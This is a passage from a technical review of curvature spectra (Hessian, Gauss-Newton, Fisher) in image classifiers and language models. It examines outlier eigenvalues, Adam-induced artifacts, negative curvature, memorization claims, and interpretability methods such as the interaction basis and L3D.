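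Wu and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. The two sets of weights were nearly at right angles, but the spaces spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the same layer overlapped strongly, which at first looks like strong evidence of shared learning. The overlap was greatest when the number of eigenvectors equaled the number of the layer's outputs, which was 120 in one layer and 64 in another.

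The shared input direction explains this overlap. If the first 120 eigenvectors pair one input direction with all 120 output directions, their span depends only on the input direction. The spans for two networks then overlap if the average inputs to that layer point in similar directions. Averages of non-negative vectors tend to do so even when the two networks have learned different features, so the overlap is weak evidence that the networks have stored the same knowledge in the same place.

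### Outliers before any learning

Untrained networks can have outliers too. Karakida and colleagues used mean-field theory, which replaces sums over many random units with their averages, to study wide networks with random weights. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, they found that the $C$ largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are much larger than the others before training. The derivation assumes that the weights used to compute gradients are independent of those used to compute outputs, although real networks use the same weights for both. Wu and colleagues proved a related result for wide two-layer networks with random weights and random data: the Hessian with respect to the layer's outputs has approximately rank $C-1$. Random data contain no classes to learn, so we cannot conclude from the number of outliers alone that a network has learned any.

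The formula for $G$ suggests where these early outliers come from. An untrained network gives every label a probability of roughly $1/C$, whatever the input. The gradient for a label then depends on the input only through the derivatives of the scores. If these derivatives have a large component in common across inputs, that component adds up over the dataset and produces up to $C-1$ large eigenvalues. The limit is one fewer than the number of scores because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Here the outliers reflect the network's output labels and do not depend on the true classes of the images.

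Papyan's measurements during training fit this account. On ImageNet, Papyan plotted the averages $m_{cc'}$ in two dimensions, using a method that places similar vectors close together. After the first pass through the data, the averages were grouped by label $c'$, and later by true class $c$. The change came at around pass 10 of 350 for one architecture and pass 18 for another. The plots showed ten randomly chosen classes, and plots of this kind can exaggerate how separate groups are. Still, the regrouping is better evidence of learning than the number of outliers, because the gradients can group by true class only if the network responds differently to images of different classes.

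Anyone who interprets an outlier as learned structure should therefore compare it with the same network before training, or check that its eigenvector lines up with the class means. The comparison should also specify the matrix, because the full Hessian can have negative eigenvalues that the Fisher matrix cannot. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominated the full Hessian at the start of training but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the total.

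### Whether networks learn along their outliers

If the outliers reflect the classes, one might expect training to happen mainly along their eigenvectors. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found evidence that seemed to support this. For a task with $k$ classes, they measured the share of the gradient's squared length in the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors. The share started small and quickly rose to nearly one, both in a small fully connected network and in larger convolutional ones.

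The span of the top ten eigenvectors also changed little over long periods of training, unlike the span of the next ten. Stability began to decline when the space included more than nine eigenvectors, one fewer than the number of classes. But individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the space. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in this small, slowly changing space.

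They also measured the cosine between the gradient and its product with the Hessian, which takes much less computation than finding eigenvectors. A value near one suggests that the gradient lies in the space spanned by the top eigenvectors. The cosine averaged 0.96 or 0.97 for the networks trained on digits with correct labels and 0.86 for networks trained on randomly assigned labels. They estimated that a random vector in the top space would have a cosine of about 0.87. Gradients therefore concentrate in the top space even when the labels are random and the network can only memorize them.

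Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the suggestion directly. They trained three small networks in the ordinary way: a fully connected network on 5,000 digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labeled as positive or negative. At each step they divided the length of the gradient's component in the top-$k$ space by the gradient's full length. Once a running average of this ratio passed 0.95, they continued training with either the full updates, only the component of each update inside the top-$k$ space, or only the component outside it. They recomputed the top-$k$ space at every step.

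Updates inside the top space stopped reducing the loss and eventually raised it slightly. Updates outside it reduced the loss about as well as ordinary training. At the switch, the convolutional network had a training accuracy of about 53% and the transformer 69%, so both still had much to learn. The results were the same with other optimizers, including Adam, the usual choice for language models.

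A gradient can meet the 0.95 threshold and still have a substantial component outside the top space. Song and colleagues measured the fraction using lengths, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues used squared lengths. A gradient with 95% of its length inside the top space has about 90% of its squared length there, and the component outside is 31% as long as the whole gradient. In the experiments the fraction then stayed close to one, so the updates outside the top space were often shorter than this, but they were never negligible.

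Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss shaped like a narrow valley,

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\,(1000x^2 + y^2).$$

The curvature is 1,000 along $x$ and 1 along $y$. Training quickly brings $x$ close to zero, but the random choice of examples keeps pushing it slightly away from zero. At the point $(0.01, 0.5)$, the gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, so more than 99.8% of its length is along $x$. The remaining loss is 0.05 from $x$ and 0.125 from $y$. Updates along $x$ alone can therefore remove at most 0.05, and the noise soon brings some of that back. Further progress has to come from moving along the flat direction, $y$, even though the gradient has only a small component in that direction.

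When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the full dataset, which removes the noise, the gradient almost immediately left the top space. It returned when they switched back. With large steps on the full dataset, the gradient also lay in the top space, but this was because the weights kept overshooting from one side of the valley to the other.

Adam's behavior is consistent with this. Song and colleagues measured how far each optimizer moved the weights relative to the gradient, inside and outside the top space. For plain gradient descent on the transformer, this ratio was 0.01 in both. For Adam with momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, it averaged 0.0004 inside and 2.66 outside. Adam also reduced the loss much faster.

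Ghorbani and colleagues had already made a similar argument. They found that in a network without batch normalization, almost all of the gradient lay in the outlier directions, yet it was nearly perpendicular to the path from the current weights to the final ones. Eigenvalues close to zero made up almost half of the total magnitude of the spectrum, so the flat directions together mattered a great deal.

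Song and colleagues switched methods partway through training, so their experiments do not rule out that the steep directions matter early on. They do matter early in the valley example, where $x$ reaches its best value first. The results also do not mean that networks can only learn in high-dimensional spaces. Song and colleagues cite a study that trained a small image classifier in only 15 dimensions without losing accuracy. Those dimensions came from the path the weights had taken in earlier training, which in the valley runs mostly along $y$. A steep direction shows where a change would immediately damage what the network can already do, which may not be where the network is still learning.

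### Classes without their features

In these experiments, the number of outliers depended on the number of output categories. It was about the same for ten kinds of digits as for ten kinds of photographed objects, although recognizing a cat requires very different features from recognizing a seven. If outliers corresponded to features such as fur, wheels or curved strokes, their number would depend on how many features a task requires, and it might be higher in wider networks, which have room for more features.

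In Papyan's derivation, a class mean averages the gradients of all the images in a class, so anything that distinguishes a black cat from a white one cancels out. The average keeps the change in the weights that makes "cat" more or less likely for cats in general. A feature that cats and dogs share can contribute to both class means, but it does not produce its own outlier.

Classes do not have one eigenvector each. The outlier eigenvalues are often similar in size, so their eigenvectors mix easily, and a single eigenvector can combine "cat" and "truck" in meaningless proportions. This mixing may be why Gur-Ari and colleagues saw individual eigenvectors rotate while the space they spanned stayed in place. Averaging a class's gradients is a better way to find a direction for that class, and it requires no eigenvectors.

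These outlier directions have practical uses, such as editing a classifier by moving its weights along them. In language models, vocabulary tokens play a similar role to classes. But differences between members of the same class belong to the within-class scatter, and therefore to the bulk of the spectrum. To find the features that distinguish a black cat from a white one, or one memorized image from another, one has to search among millions of small eigenvalues whose individual eigenvectors the Lanczos algorithm cannot separate.

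## Measured spectra of language models

A ten-class image classifier has about ten outlier eigenvalues. Choosing the next token is a classification task with thousands of classes, so a language model might be expected to have thousands of outliers. Meterez and colleagues found roughly that in their 150-million-parameter model. They also found a long tail that no type of layer dominates, and a few extreme eigenvalues that may come from the optimizer rather than from anything the model learned.

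The language model was trained in three separate runs on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The runs used batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, which meant about 2.9 million, 46,000 and 2,900 updates respectively. Spectra were estimated at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, and they changed little over the second half.

The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 40% of the weights would have been in the input embeddings and the unembedding layer, which turns the final internal states into token scores. The smaller vocabulary reduced this share to 10%, which is closer to the share in larger models.

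### Raw and rescaled curvature

Each checkpoint has four spectra, because Meterez and colleagues computed both the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian, with and without the rescaling that the Adam optimizer applies. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $\nu$ of the squared gradient, and it divides the weight's update by $\sqrt\nu+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these divisors. Podorozhny shows that Adam without momentum is ordinary gradient descent in the variables $D^{1/2}w$, as long as $D$ changes slowly. The Hessian in those variables is

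$$\tilde H = D^{-1/2} H D^{-1/2}.$$

Suppose that two weights have the Hessian $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and that the divisors happen to be 100 and 1. Then $\tilde H$ is the identity matrix and the steep direction is gone. Now rotate the same Hessian by 45 degrees, so that its steep direction combines both weights equally:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the divisors again match the diagonal, both are 50.5, and the eigenvalues of $\tilde H$ are 1.98 and 0.02, so their ratio is still 100. Adam can even out differences in curvature between single weights, but not between different combinations of the same weights.

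The rescaled spectrum is the right one for studying how Adam trains a model, but the raw Hessian describes how the loss changes when a researcher edits weights directly. A direction that is steep in the raw Hessian may be flat after rescaling, and vice versa.

Meterez and colleagues used different learning-rate multipliers for different layers and built them into all four matrices, so even the raw spectra include this adjustment. The multiplier for the intermediate layers was 1/1,024, and this choice may partly determine which layers look steepest.

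### A head the size of the vocabulary

At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum of the rescaled matrices split into a head and a tail at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue, a number equal to the vocabulary size. The eigenvectors in the head lay mostly in the unembedding layer. At batch size 1,024, this pattern disappeared. The Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian agreed best in the head at the two smaller batch sizes.

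The formula for the unembedding layer suggests why there is about one large eigenvalue per token. Let $h$ be the model's final internal state at some position and $p_t$ the probability it gives to token $t$. The layer has one row of weights per token. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, the block for row $t$, and the block that couples rows $t$ and $s$, are

$$G_{tt} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_t(1-p_t)\,hh^\top\big], \qquad G_{ts} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_t\,p_s\,hh^\top\big].$$

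If the model spread its probability evenly over 8,192 tokens, each block coupling two tokens would be about 8,000 times smaller than a diagonal block. The matrix would then be nearly block-diagonal, with one block per token. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes this structure to a large number of output classes. A token's block has one large eigenvalue if the states in which that token is likely point in similar directions. Meterez and colleagues connect the head to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier's final states to gather around one average per class.

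These outliers therefore correspond to output tokens rather than facts, because a token such as "Paris" has only one row in the unembedding layer, no matter how many sentences end in it. Tokens with similar eigenvalues can also mix within one eigenvector, as classes do in image classifiers.

Token frequency helps explain why the head depends on batch size. In a simplified vocabulary model, *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that the eigenvalues of the raw Hessian are the token frequencies themselves, so the loss has 10,000 times less curvature in the direction of a token that is 10,000 times rarer than another.

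What Adam does to this difference depends on how $\nu$ grows with frequency. *Ember* (2026) works this out for input embeddings. For one weight in the row of a token with frequency $p$, in a batch of $M$ positions treated as independent, the expected squared gradient is

$$\frac{p}{M}\,s + \frac{M-1}{M}\,p^2\mu^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the weight's average gradient when the token occurs, and $s$ is its average squared gradient. If the term with $s$ dominates, $\sqrt\nu$ grows as $\sqrt p$, and dividing by it shrinks a 10,000-fold difference in curvature to a 100-fold one. If the term with $\mu^2$ dominates, $\sqrt\nu$ grows in proportion to $p$ and the difference disappears.

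The $\mu^2$ term is larger roughly when $Mp\,\mu^2 > s$. A token with a frequency of one in 10,000 occurs on average $Mp = 0.1$ times in the smallest batches used by Meterez and colleagues and $Mp = 105$ times in the largest. The condition cannot hold in the smallest batches, because $\mu^2$ never exceeds $s$. It holds in the largest when $\mu^2$ is more than about 1% of $s$.

This fits Meterez and colleagues' explanation that Adam removes the head at large batch sizes but only takes its square root at small ones. The support is indirect because the formula describes input embeddings rather than the unembedding layer, and the $\mu^2$ term vanishes if a token's gradients average to zero. Either way, the head can disappear from the rescaled spectrum even if the model has learned nothing different about its tokens.

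### The power-law tail

Below the head, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. Meterez and colleagues estimate $\alpha \approx 0.96$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\alpha \approx 0.65$ for the Hessian. From the 100,000th to the 10 millionth, the eigenvalues therefore fall by a factor of 83 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 20 for the Hessian. Neither the batch size nor Adam's rescaling changed the exponents. When shifted to meet at the millionth eigenvalue, the curves nearly coincided over this range, most clearly for the Gauss-Newton matrix.

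A power-law spectrum has no gap between steep and flat directions, so any cutoff between them is the researcher's choice. The small eigenvalues are also numerous enough to have a large combined total. With an exponent near 1, the eigenvalues ranked from 1 million to 10 million sum to about as much as those ranked from 100,000 to 1 million.

Earlier reports of power laws mostly concern larger eigenvalues. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) based its claim on the 6,000 largest, which would all belong to the head in the model of Meterez and colleagues. Extending such a fit to smaller eigenvalues is risky. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) fitted curves to the largest eigenvalues of networks small enough that all their eigenvalues could be computed. The curves matched the eigenvalues used for the fit but overestimated the smaller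 ones.

*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported power-law Hessian spectra in both image networks and language models. It found that the power-law structure could predict how well a language model generalizes during training, whereas the usual sharpness measures were nearly useless. A more cautious abstract of the paper, on a ByteDance website, limits this claim to some occasions. Even if the prediction were reliable, the spectrum would summarize the whole model and would not show where in the weights any ability lies.

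A power-law spectrum is not by itself evidence of learning. Word frequencies fall roughly as one over their rank. In the simplified vocabulary model, where the eigenvalues are the token frequencies, this alone produces a power-law spectrum with exponent 1. The model uses squared error and is linear in its weights, so its Hessian, and therefore the power law, is the same before and after training.

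Token frequency probably does not explain the tail that Meterez and colleagues measured. If token frequency acted through separate weights for each token, Adam's rescaling at small batch sizes would have cut the exponent to about ½, but the measured exponent stayed the same. A spectrum of the untrained model would show more directly how much of the tail comes from learning, but the earliest spectrum in the study was taken 10% of the way through training.

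### Which layers the tail occupies

Meterez and colleagues found that each layer type's share of the squared length of the tail eigenvectors was roughly equal to its share of the model's weights.

A random direction would give the same result, so the tail as a whole is not concentrated in attention layers, MLP layers or embeddings. Individual flat eigenvectors could still be concentrated in particular layers, because each estimate averages over a large group of them. If half the eigenvectors in a group lay entirely in one layer and the other half entirely in another of equal size, the shares would be the same as if every eigenvector were spread evenly over both. The measurement rules out the flat directions being confined to one type of layer, but not finer structure within layers.

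In 2024 work cited by Meterez and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues measured the Hessian's spectrum separately for each parameter block of a transformer and found that it varies greatly between blocks. They used this finding to design a version of Adam that needs less memory. Their result is compatible with that of Meterez and colleagues, who instead asked how the eigenvectors of the whole matrix divide among layer types, after including the learning-rate multipliers.

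The tail matters for further training as well. On a quadratic loss, the amount by which training could still lower the loss is a sum over eigenvectors $u_i$:

$$L - L^\star = \sum_i \frac{(u_i\cdot\nabla L)^2}{2\lambda_i}.$$

Meterez and colleagues estimated that, at the end of training, the terms for the rescaled Gauss-Newton matrix fall only as $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$ within the part of the tail they could resolve. At that rate, each tenfold range of ranks holds six to eight times as much of the remaining loss as the range before it. For the rescaled Hessian, they estimated $i^{-0.3}$ to $i^{-0.6}$, which gives a factor of 2.5 to 5. Most of the remaining improvement is therefore spread thinly over a huge number of flat directions, which agrees with what Song and colleagues found when they confined training to the steep ones. However, the sum measures how much the model could still improve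 rather than what it already stores.

### Outliers from rare tokens and dead neurons

Adam's rescaling can also create steep directions. Suppose two weights both have a raw curvature of $10^{-6}$. The first has a typical gradient of $10^{-4}$, so its rescaled curvature is about 0.01. The second has received no gradient for so long that its $\nu$ is almost zero. Its divisor is then roughly $\varepsilon$, which was $10^{-8}$ in the runs of Meterez and colleagues, so its rescaled curvature is about 100. The second weight therefore looks 10,000 times steeper than the first, although their raw curvatures are equal.

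Rare tokens cause this in the embedding layer. A token's embedding receives no gradient from batches that lack the token, so its $\nu$ shrinks exponentially while the token is absent. Meterez and colleagues averaged $\nu$ over about 1% of training. After an absence ten times as long, $\nu$ has fallen by a factor of about 22,000, and the rescaled curvature has grown about 150-fold. Rescaling can therefore place a rare token's directions, which are flat in the raw spectrum, among the steepest in the model.

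An outlier of this kind appears only when the token was absent from recent training batches but occurs in the text used to compute the Hessian. If the token is missing from that text too, the raw curvature of its embedding is zero and stays zero after rescaling.

Nearly dead neurons, which are inactive on almost every input, can have the same effect. They are in the MLP layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each position separately, and the weights leading into them rarely receive a gradient. At batch size 1,024, Meterez and colleagues found extreme positive and negative outliers in the rescaled Hessian, whose eigenvectors lay entirely in the MLP input matrices. They suspect that nearly dead neurons caused these outliers but did not check which neurons were involved.

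Their other results make this plausible. The raw Hessian and the raw Gauss-Newton matrix agreed in the head at every batch size, so the extreme outliers seem to appear only after rescaling. The explanation is also consistent with outliers of both signs. With a smooth activation function, the residual part of the Hessian includes the neuron's second derivative multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to its output, and this product can be positive or negative. A simple test would be to recompute the spectrum with a higher minimum for $\nu$, which should shrink any outliers caused by rescaling.

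An eigenvector can be informative even when its eigenvalue is misleading. For example, a neuron that is active on one input in a million may detect something real, such as a rare phrase. Adam's rescaling exaggerates the curvature along the corresponding direction, but that direction may still belong to a specialized mechanism.

These outliers also disrupted experiments. When Meterez and colleagues froze Adam's divisors and continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, nearly every run diverged after a single spike. They had to remove the 1% of sequences with the largest rescaled curvature.

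Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, ran into the same problem, so they used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and filtered their measurement text. They counted a token as rare if it had not yet occurred in training, had occurred less than once per update on average, or had been absent for the last 20 updates. This gave 72 rare tokens. They dropped every sequence that contained one, along with sequences that repeated a fairly uncommon token more than 32 times. Together the filters removed 5.7% of the text. This is sensible for studying training, but it is a drawback for anyone looking for stored knowledge, because rare names and unusual strings may be concentrated in the removed text.

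The largest eigenvalue also depends on the learning rate $\eta$. Each step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the error grows once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Training with large batches tends to raise the curvature until it is close to this limit, which is called the edge of stability. Adam has a similar limit on the rescaled curvature, though noise from small batches can shift this limit.

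Cai and colleagues continued training language model checkpoints on a quadratic approximation of the loss, after adding just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative eigenvalues. In one example, training was stable at the original learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Many of their checkpoints were similarly close to the highest stable learning rate, although those from runs with small batches or very low learning rates were not. After a moderate cut in the learning rate, the highest stable rate sometimes fell toward the new rate as training continued. Two models that have learned the same things can therefore have different largest eigenvalues because of their training settings.

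### How large the negative eigenvalues are

Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in both the raw and the rescaled Hessian. In the rescaled Hessian, the largest negative eigenvalues were about as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at batch size 1,024. Cai and colleagues measured rescaled curvature at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. They also found widespread negative eigenvalues, but after the early phase of training these were usually less than 10% as large in magnitude as the top positive eigenvalue.

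| | Meterez and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 150 million weights | 43 million to 787 million weights |
| Measurement text | the same 10 million tokens for every product | a new batch for every product, without rare tokens |
| Method | 1,200 Lanczos steps | repeated runs of 50 or 100 power-iteration steps |
| Largest negative eigenvalue, relative to the largest positive one | about equal at batch size 64, much larger at 1,024 | usually below 10% |

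Cai and colleagues used a new batch for each product because a single batch exaggerates negative curvature. Suppose one batch has curvature −1 along a direction $a$ and +1 along a direction $b$, and another batch has the reverse. Each batch has a smallest eigenvalue of −1, but their average has no curvature in either direction. On average, the smallest eigenvalue of a batch is at or below that of the full dataset. When Cai and colleagues ran the Lanczos algorithm on ten separate batches from one checkpoint, the top eigenvectors agreed closely across batches, but those with the most negative eigenvalues were almost at right angles.

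Ten million tokens is far more than one small batch, so this bias may not explain the large negative eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues found. But they did not rule it out, because their comparison of 10 million with 100 million tokens used the rescaled Gauss-Newton matrix, which cannot have negative eigenvalues.

The gap seems more likely to come from how the two groups handled rare events. Meterez and colleagues included the same rare sequences in every product, so a neuron activated by only a few of them could produce a large eigenvalue. Cai and colleagues filtered out many such sequences, and a run of 50 steps on new batches could miss the rest. The two groups also trained their models differently. For example, only one used weight decay. Applying both methods to the same checkpoint would show how much of the gap comes from measurement.

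### The 120-billion-parameter model

Granziol and Juarev also found large negative eigenvalues in the raw Hessian of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model, which they measured on short passages from Wikipedia articles. They ran ten Lanczos steps, which is too few to resolve the tail but enough to detect eigenvalues of this size.

Granziol and Juarev take the negative eigenvalues to mean that the model has clearly not memorized the text, because directions of steep descent remain. They add that this may bear on hallucination, since a model can only imperfectly recall text it has not memorized. They consider the plot only indicative, because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data.

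This argument is partly correct, because negative eigenvalues do rule out perfect memorization of the whole sample. If the model gave every actual next token a probability of one, the residual part of the Hessian would be zero and no eigenvalue could be negative. But a loss above zero also rules out perfect memorization, and measuring the loss takes only one forward pass.

The eigenvalues cannot support the stronger reading, because negative curvature does not depend on whether a model can recall a particular passage. Consider a model with two weights that predicts one of two tokens. It gives the first token the probability $\sigma(w_1w_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the first token is correct 90% of the time. At $w_1=w_2=0$ the model predicts 50%, and the Hessian is

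$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.4 and −0.4. Training can raise the prediction to 90%, for example at $w_1=w_2\approx1.48$. The eigenvalues there are about 0.4 and 0, so the negative curvature is gone, yet the model has not memorized a single example and still cannot tell which token will come next. The negative eigenvalue came from a wrong estimate of a frequency.

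The loss can have negative curvature at a point where it has no slope. In the same example, the gradient is zero at $w_1=w_2=0$, but the curvature along $(1,1)$ is −0.4.

An average over many passages also cannot show which ones the model has memorized. Even if it had memorized nine passages out of ten, the tenth could still give the averaged Hessian negative eigenvalues. Stretches of only 64 tokens make recall harder to detect, because each prediction has on average only about 32 tokens of context, and the model may need more to recall a passage.

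The size of the negative eigenvalues is also uncertain. Using too small a sample of text exaggerates them, and Granziol and Juarev lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with different amounts.

They also compared two sizes of Pythia. The spectrum of the 1.4-billion-weight version was fairly consistent for finite-difference steps between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, and they suggest that curvature becomes more stable as models grow. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models, especially since the smaller one also showed clear outliers over the same range of steps.

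To test the link with memorization, researchers would need separate spectra for passages a model can reproduce word for word and for similar passages it cannot. The two sets should have the same length and similar token frequencies. The comparison should use the raw Hessian, so that Adam's treatment of rare tokens does not itself create a difference between the spectra.

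## Tests against features and mechanisms that are already known

Researchers can check curvature directions against a known answer in some small networks, either because they have worked out how the network computes its outputs or because they designed the task with a known solution. They cannot do this for a language model, because nobody has a complete account of what it has learned.

A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur in a photograph, that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in a layer's activations. A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that produces or uses features, and it corresponds to one or a few directions in weight space. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition, and it means the feature directions cannot all be at right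 angles to each other.

### Why eigenvectors can miss mechanisms

The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are always at right angles to one another, or can be chosen to be. Suppose that two equally important mechanisms have directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length one, 60 degrees apart, and that the curvature matrix is

$$M = u_1u_1^\top + u_2u_2^\top.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, with eigenvectors along the sum $u_1+u_2$ and the difference $u_1-u_2$. Each mechanism is 30 degrees from the first eigenvector and 60 degrees from the second, so neither eigenvector recovers a mechanism.

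Two perpendicular mechanisms along the sum and the difference, with importances 1.5 and 0.5, give exactly the same matrix $M$. A more accurate estimate of $M$ would not distinguish the two cases, because adding up the contributions loses the information that separates them.

Unequal importance makes the stronger mechanism easier to recover. If $u_1$ is ten times as important as $u_2$, the first eigenvector is within 3 degrees of $u_1$. The second eigenvector must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 33 degrees from $u_2$.

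In a space with billions of weights, mechanisms can be much closer to perpendicular, but the eigenvectors can still mix them. Two equally important directions with a cosine of 0.01 give eigenvalues of 1.01 and 0.99, and the eigenvectors lie along the sum and difference of the two directions. The eigenvectors separate the mechanisms only if the difference in importance is large compared with the overlap. Mechanisms of similar importance will therefore tend to mix, particularly in the tail of the spectrum, where neighboring eigenvalues are almost equal.

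### Using flat directions to simplify a network

To find the redundancy that they hoped to remove from a network's description, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the training loss with a behavioral loss, which measures how far a changed network's outputs are from those of the original:

$$L_B(w) = \frac1n\sum_i \big\|f(x_i;w) - f(x_i;w^*)\big\|^2.$$

The original weights $w^*$ are always at a minimum of this loss, even if training stopped early. Two networks with the same training loss also no longer count as equivalent if they make different mistakes.

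They identified three structures that make this loss flat. The first is a linear dependence among a layer's activations. If 100 inputs to a layer span only 90 dimensions on the dataset, and the layer has 50 outputs, then 10 × 50 = 500 weight directions have no effect. The second is a similar dependence among the gradients that reach the layer from later ones. The third is a pair of ReLU units that are active on exactly the same inputs, because the next layer's weights can then undo a mixing of the two units.

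Counting zero eigenvalues of the Hessian can overstate how much of the network is irrelevant. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, the Hessian is zero at $(0,0)$, which suggests there are no effective parameters. Either weight can move alone without changing the loss, but moving both raises it, so Bushnaq and colleagues count one effective parameter.

Flatness may also have little to do with what a network has learned. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) compares a nonlinear network with a linear one, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. On inputs rescaled to vary equally in all directions, the linear network was flat in all but 900 dimensions, and the nonlinear network's 900 steepest eigenvectors lay almost entirely within those 900 dimensions. One could therefore predict the space of steep directions from a network with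 no nonlinear features. The match was weaker when the inputs kept their original variances.

*Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more favorable theoretical account, in which features in the data make some combinations of weights steep in the Fisher matrix while symmetries leave others flat. It also distinguishes the steep combinations from those that are steep in the loss only because of a penalty on the weights, but are flat in the Fisher matrix. A combination that the data constrain tightly can still involve several features, however.

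### The interaction basis and its tests

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed new coordinates for each layer's activations, called the interaction basis, to remove the first two kinds of flatness. Their method makes the same assumptions as K-FAC, averaging activations and gradients separately and ignoring curvature between layers. It first rotates and rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and equally large, dropping any direction that never varies. It then rotates them again to line up with the directions that most affect the output, and drops any direction that has no effect.

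The resulting directions are perpendicular only in the rescaled coordinates, so in the original ones they can recover two features 60 degrees apart if the features are uncorrelated and have separate effects of different sizes. The result also stays the same under any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates, unless two eigenvalues are equal. But the basis never has more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it cannot represent features in superposition.

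In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that uses effects on the next layer instead of the final output. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of their effect on later layers.

Their first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier research had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good direction should mostly contain a single frequency. The researchers counted how many of the ten leading directions in each layer had more than 90% of their variance at one frequency. PCA and the new basis tied in three of the five networks, PCA led by 16 to 14 in another, and the new basis led by 13 to 5 in the last. The new basis included fewer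 irrelevant directions. In the middle layer, it included 3 across the five networks, while PCA included about 14.

The clearest success came from small networks that classify photographs into six kinds of animals and four kinds of vehicles. In every layer, the new basis had a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the network uses the direction, although the edit also supplies part of the answer. The distinction also groups the output classes, so it resembles the class structure behind outlier eigenvalues more than a feature such as fur.

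The method did not carry over to language models. In GPT2-small, the first four directions in a middle layer mostly encoded a word's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. A random selection of the other directions was hard to interpret, and PCA gave similar results. In both bases, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions between directions before the loss rose by 0.1. They suspect that the method failed because the number of directions is limited. This is plausible given superposition, but the experiment does not rule out other causes, such as averaging activations and gradients separately.

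### Sparse directions instead of perpendicular ones

If each input uses only a few mechanisms, one can look for directions that explain each input separately. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, did this with a method known as L3D. It works as follows:

1. Take an input, and use the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference.
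2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the two outputs.
3. Learn a set of weight directions such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each gradient approximately.

The directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more or fewer of them than a layer has dimensions. With squared error, each gradient is the difference in outputs multiplied by the derivatives that also make up the Gauss-Newton matrix. L3D therefore starts from much the same information as a curvature spectrum but doesn't average it into one matrix. In the 60-degree example, if every input used only one of the two mechanisms, each gradient would point along $u_1$ or $u_2$, and a sparse method could find both directions.

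Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on toy networks in which they knew what mechanisms to expect:

| Task | Expected mechanisms | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 inputs after compressing them into 2 dimensions | 5, one per input | 19% |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs, using 5 hidden units | 10, one per input | 6.4% |
| Square 5 inputs, using 4 hidden layers | 5, one per input | 32% |

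In all three cases, L3D found directions that each corresponded to a single input. The first case is a weaker test than it looks. Its five feature directions lie in a plane, so they cannot all be perpendicular, but they overlap only as activations. Chrisman and colleagues point out that each feature has its own weights in that network, so its mechanisms do not overlap in weight space. They designed the second network to have mechanisms that share weights, and coefficients recovered from the learned directions closely matched the true ones (squared correlation 0.92).

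The researchers gave L3D the correct number of directions in these three tests, which made the task easier. In another test, they used 30 inputs divided into six groups, with the inputs in each group always active together, and allowed L3D eight directions. It found one direction for each group and left two unused.

They also checked whether the directions affect the network as expected. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs that used the corresponding mechanism, even in the network that computes squares. Larger moves also began to affect other inputs, though much less. This is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction, because it tests how the network behaves some distance from the point where they computed the gradients.

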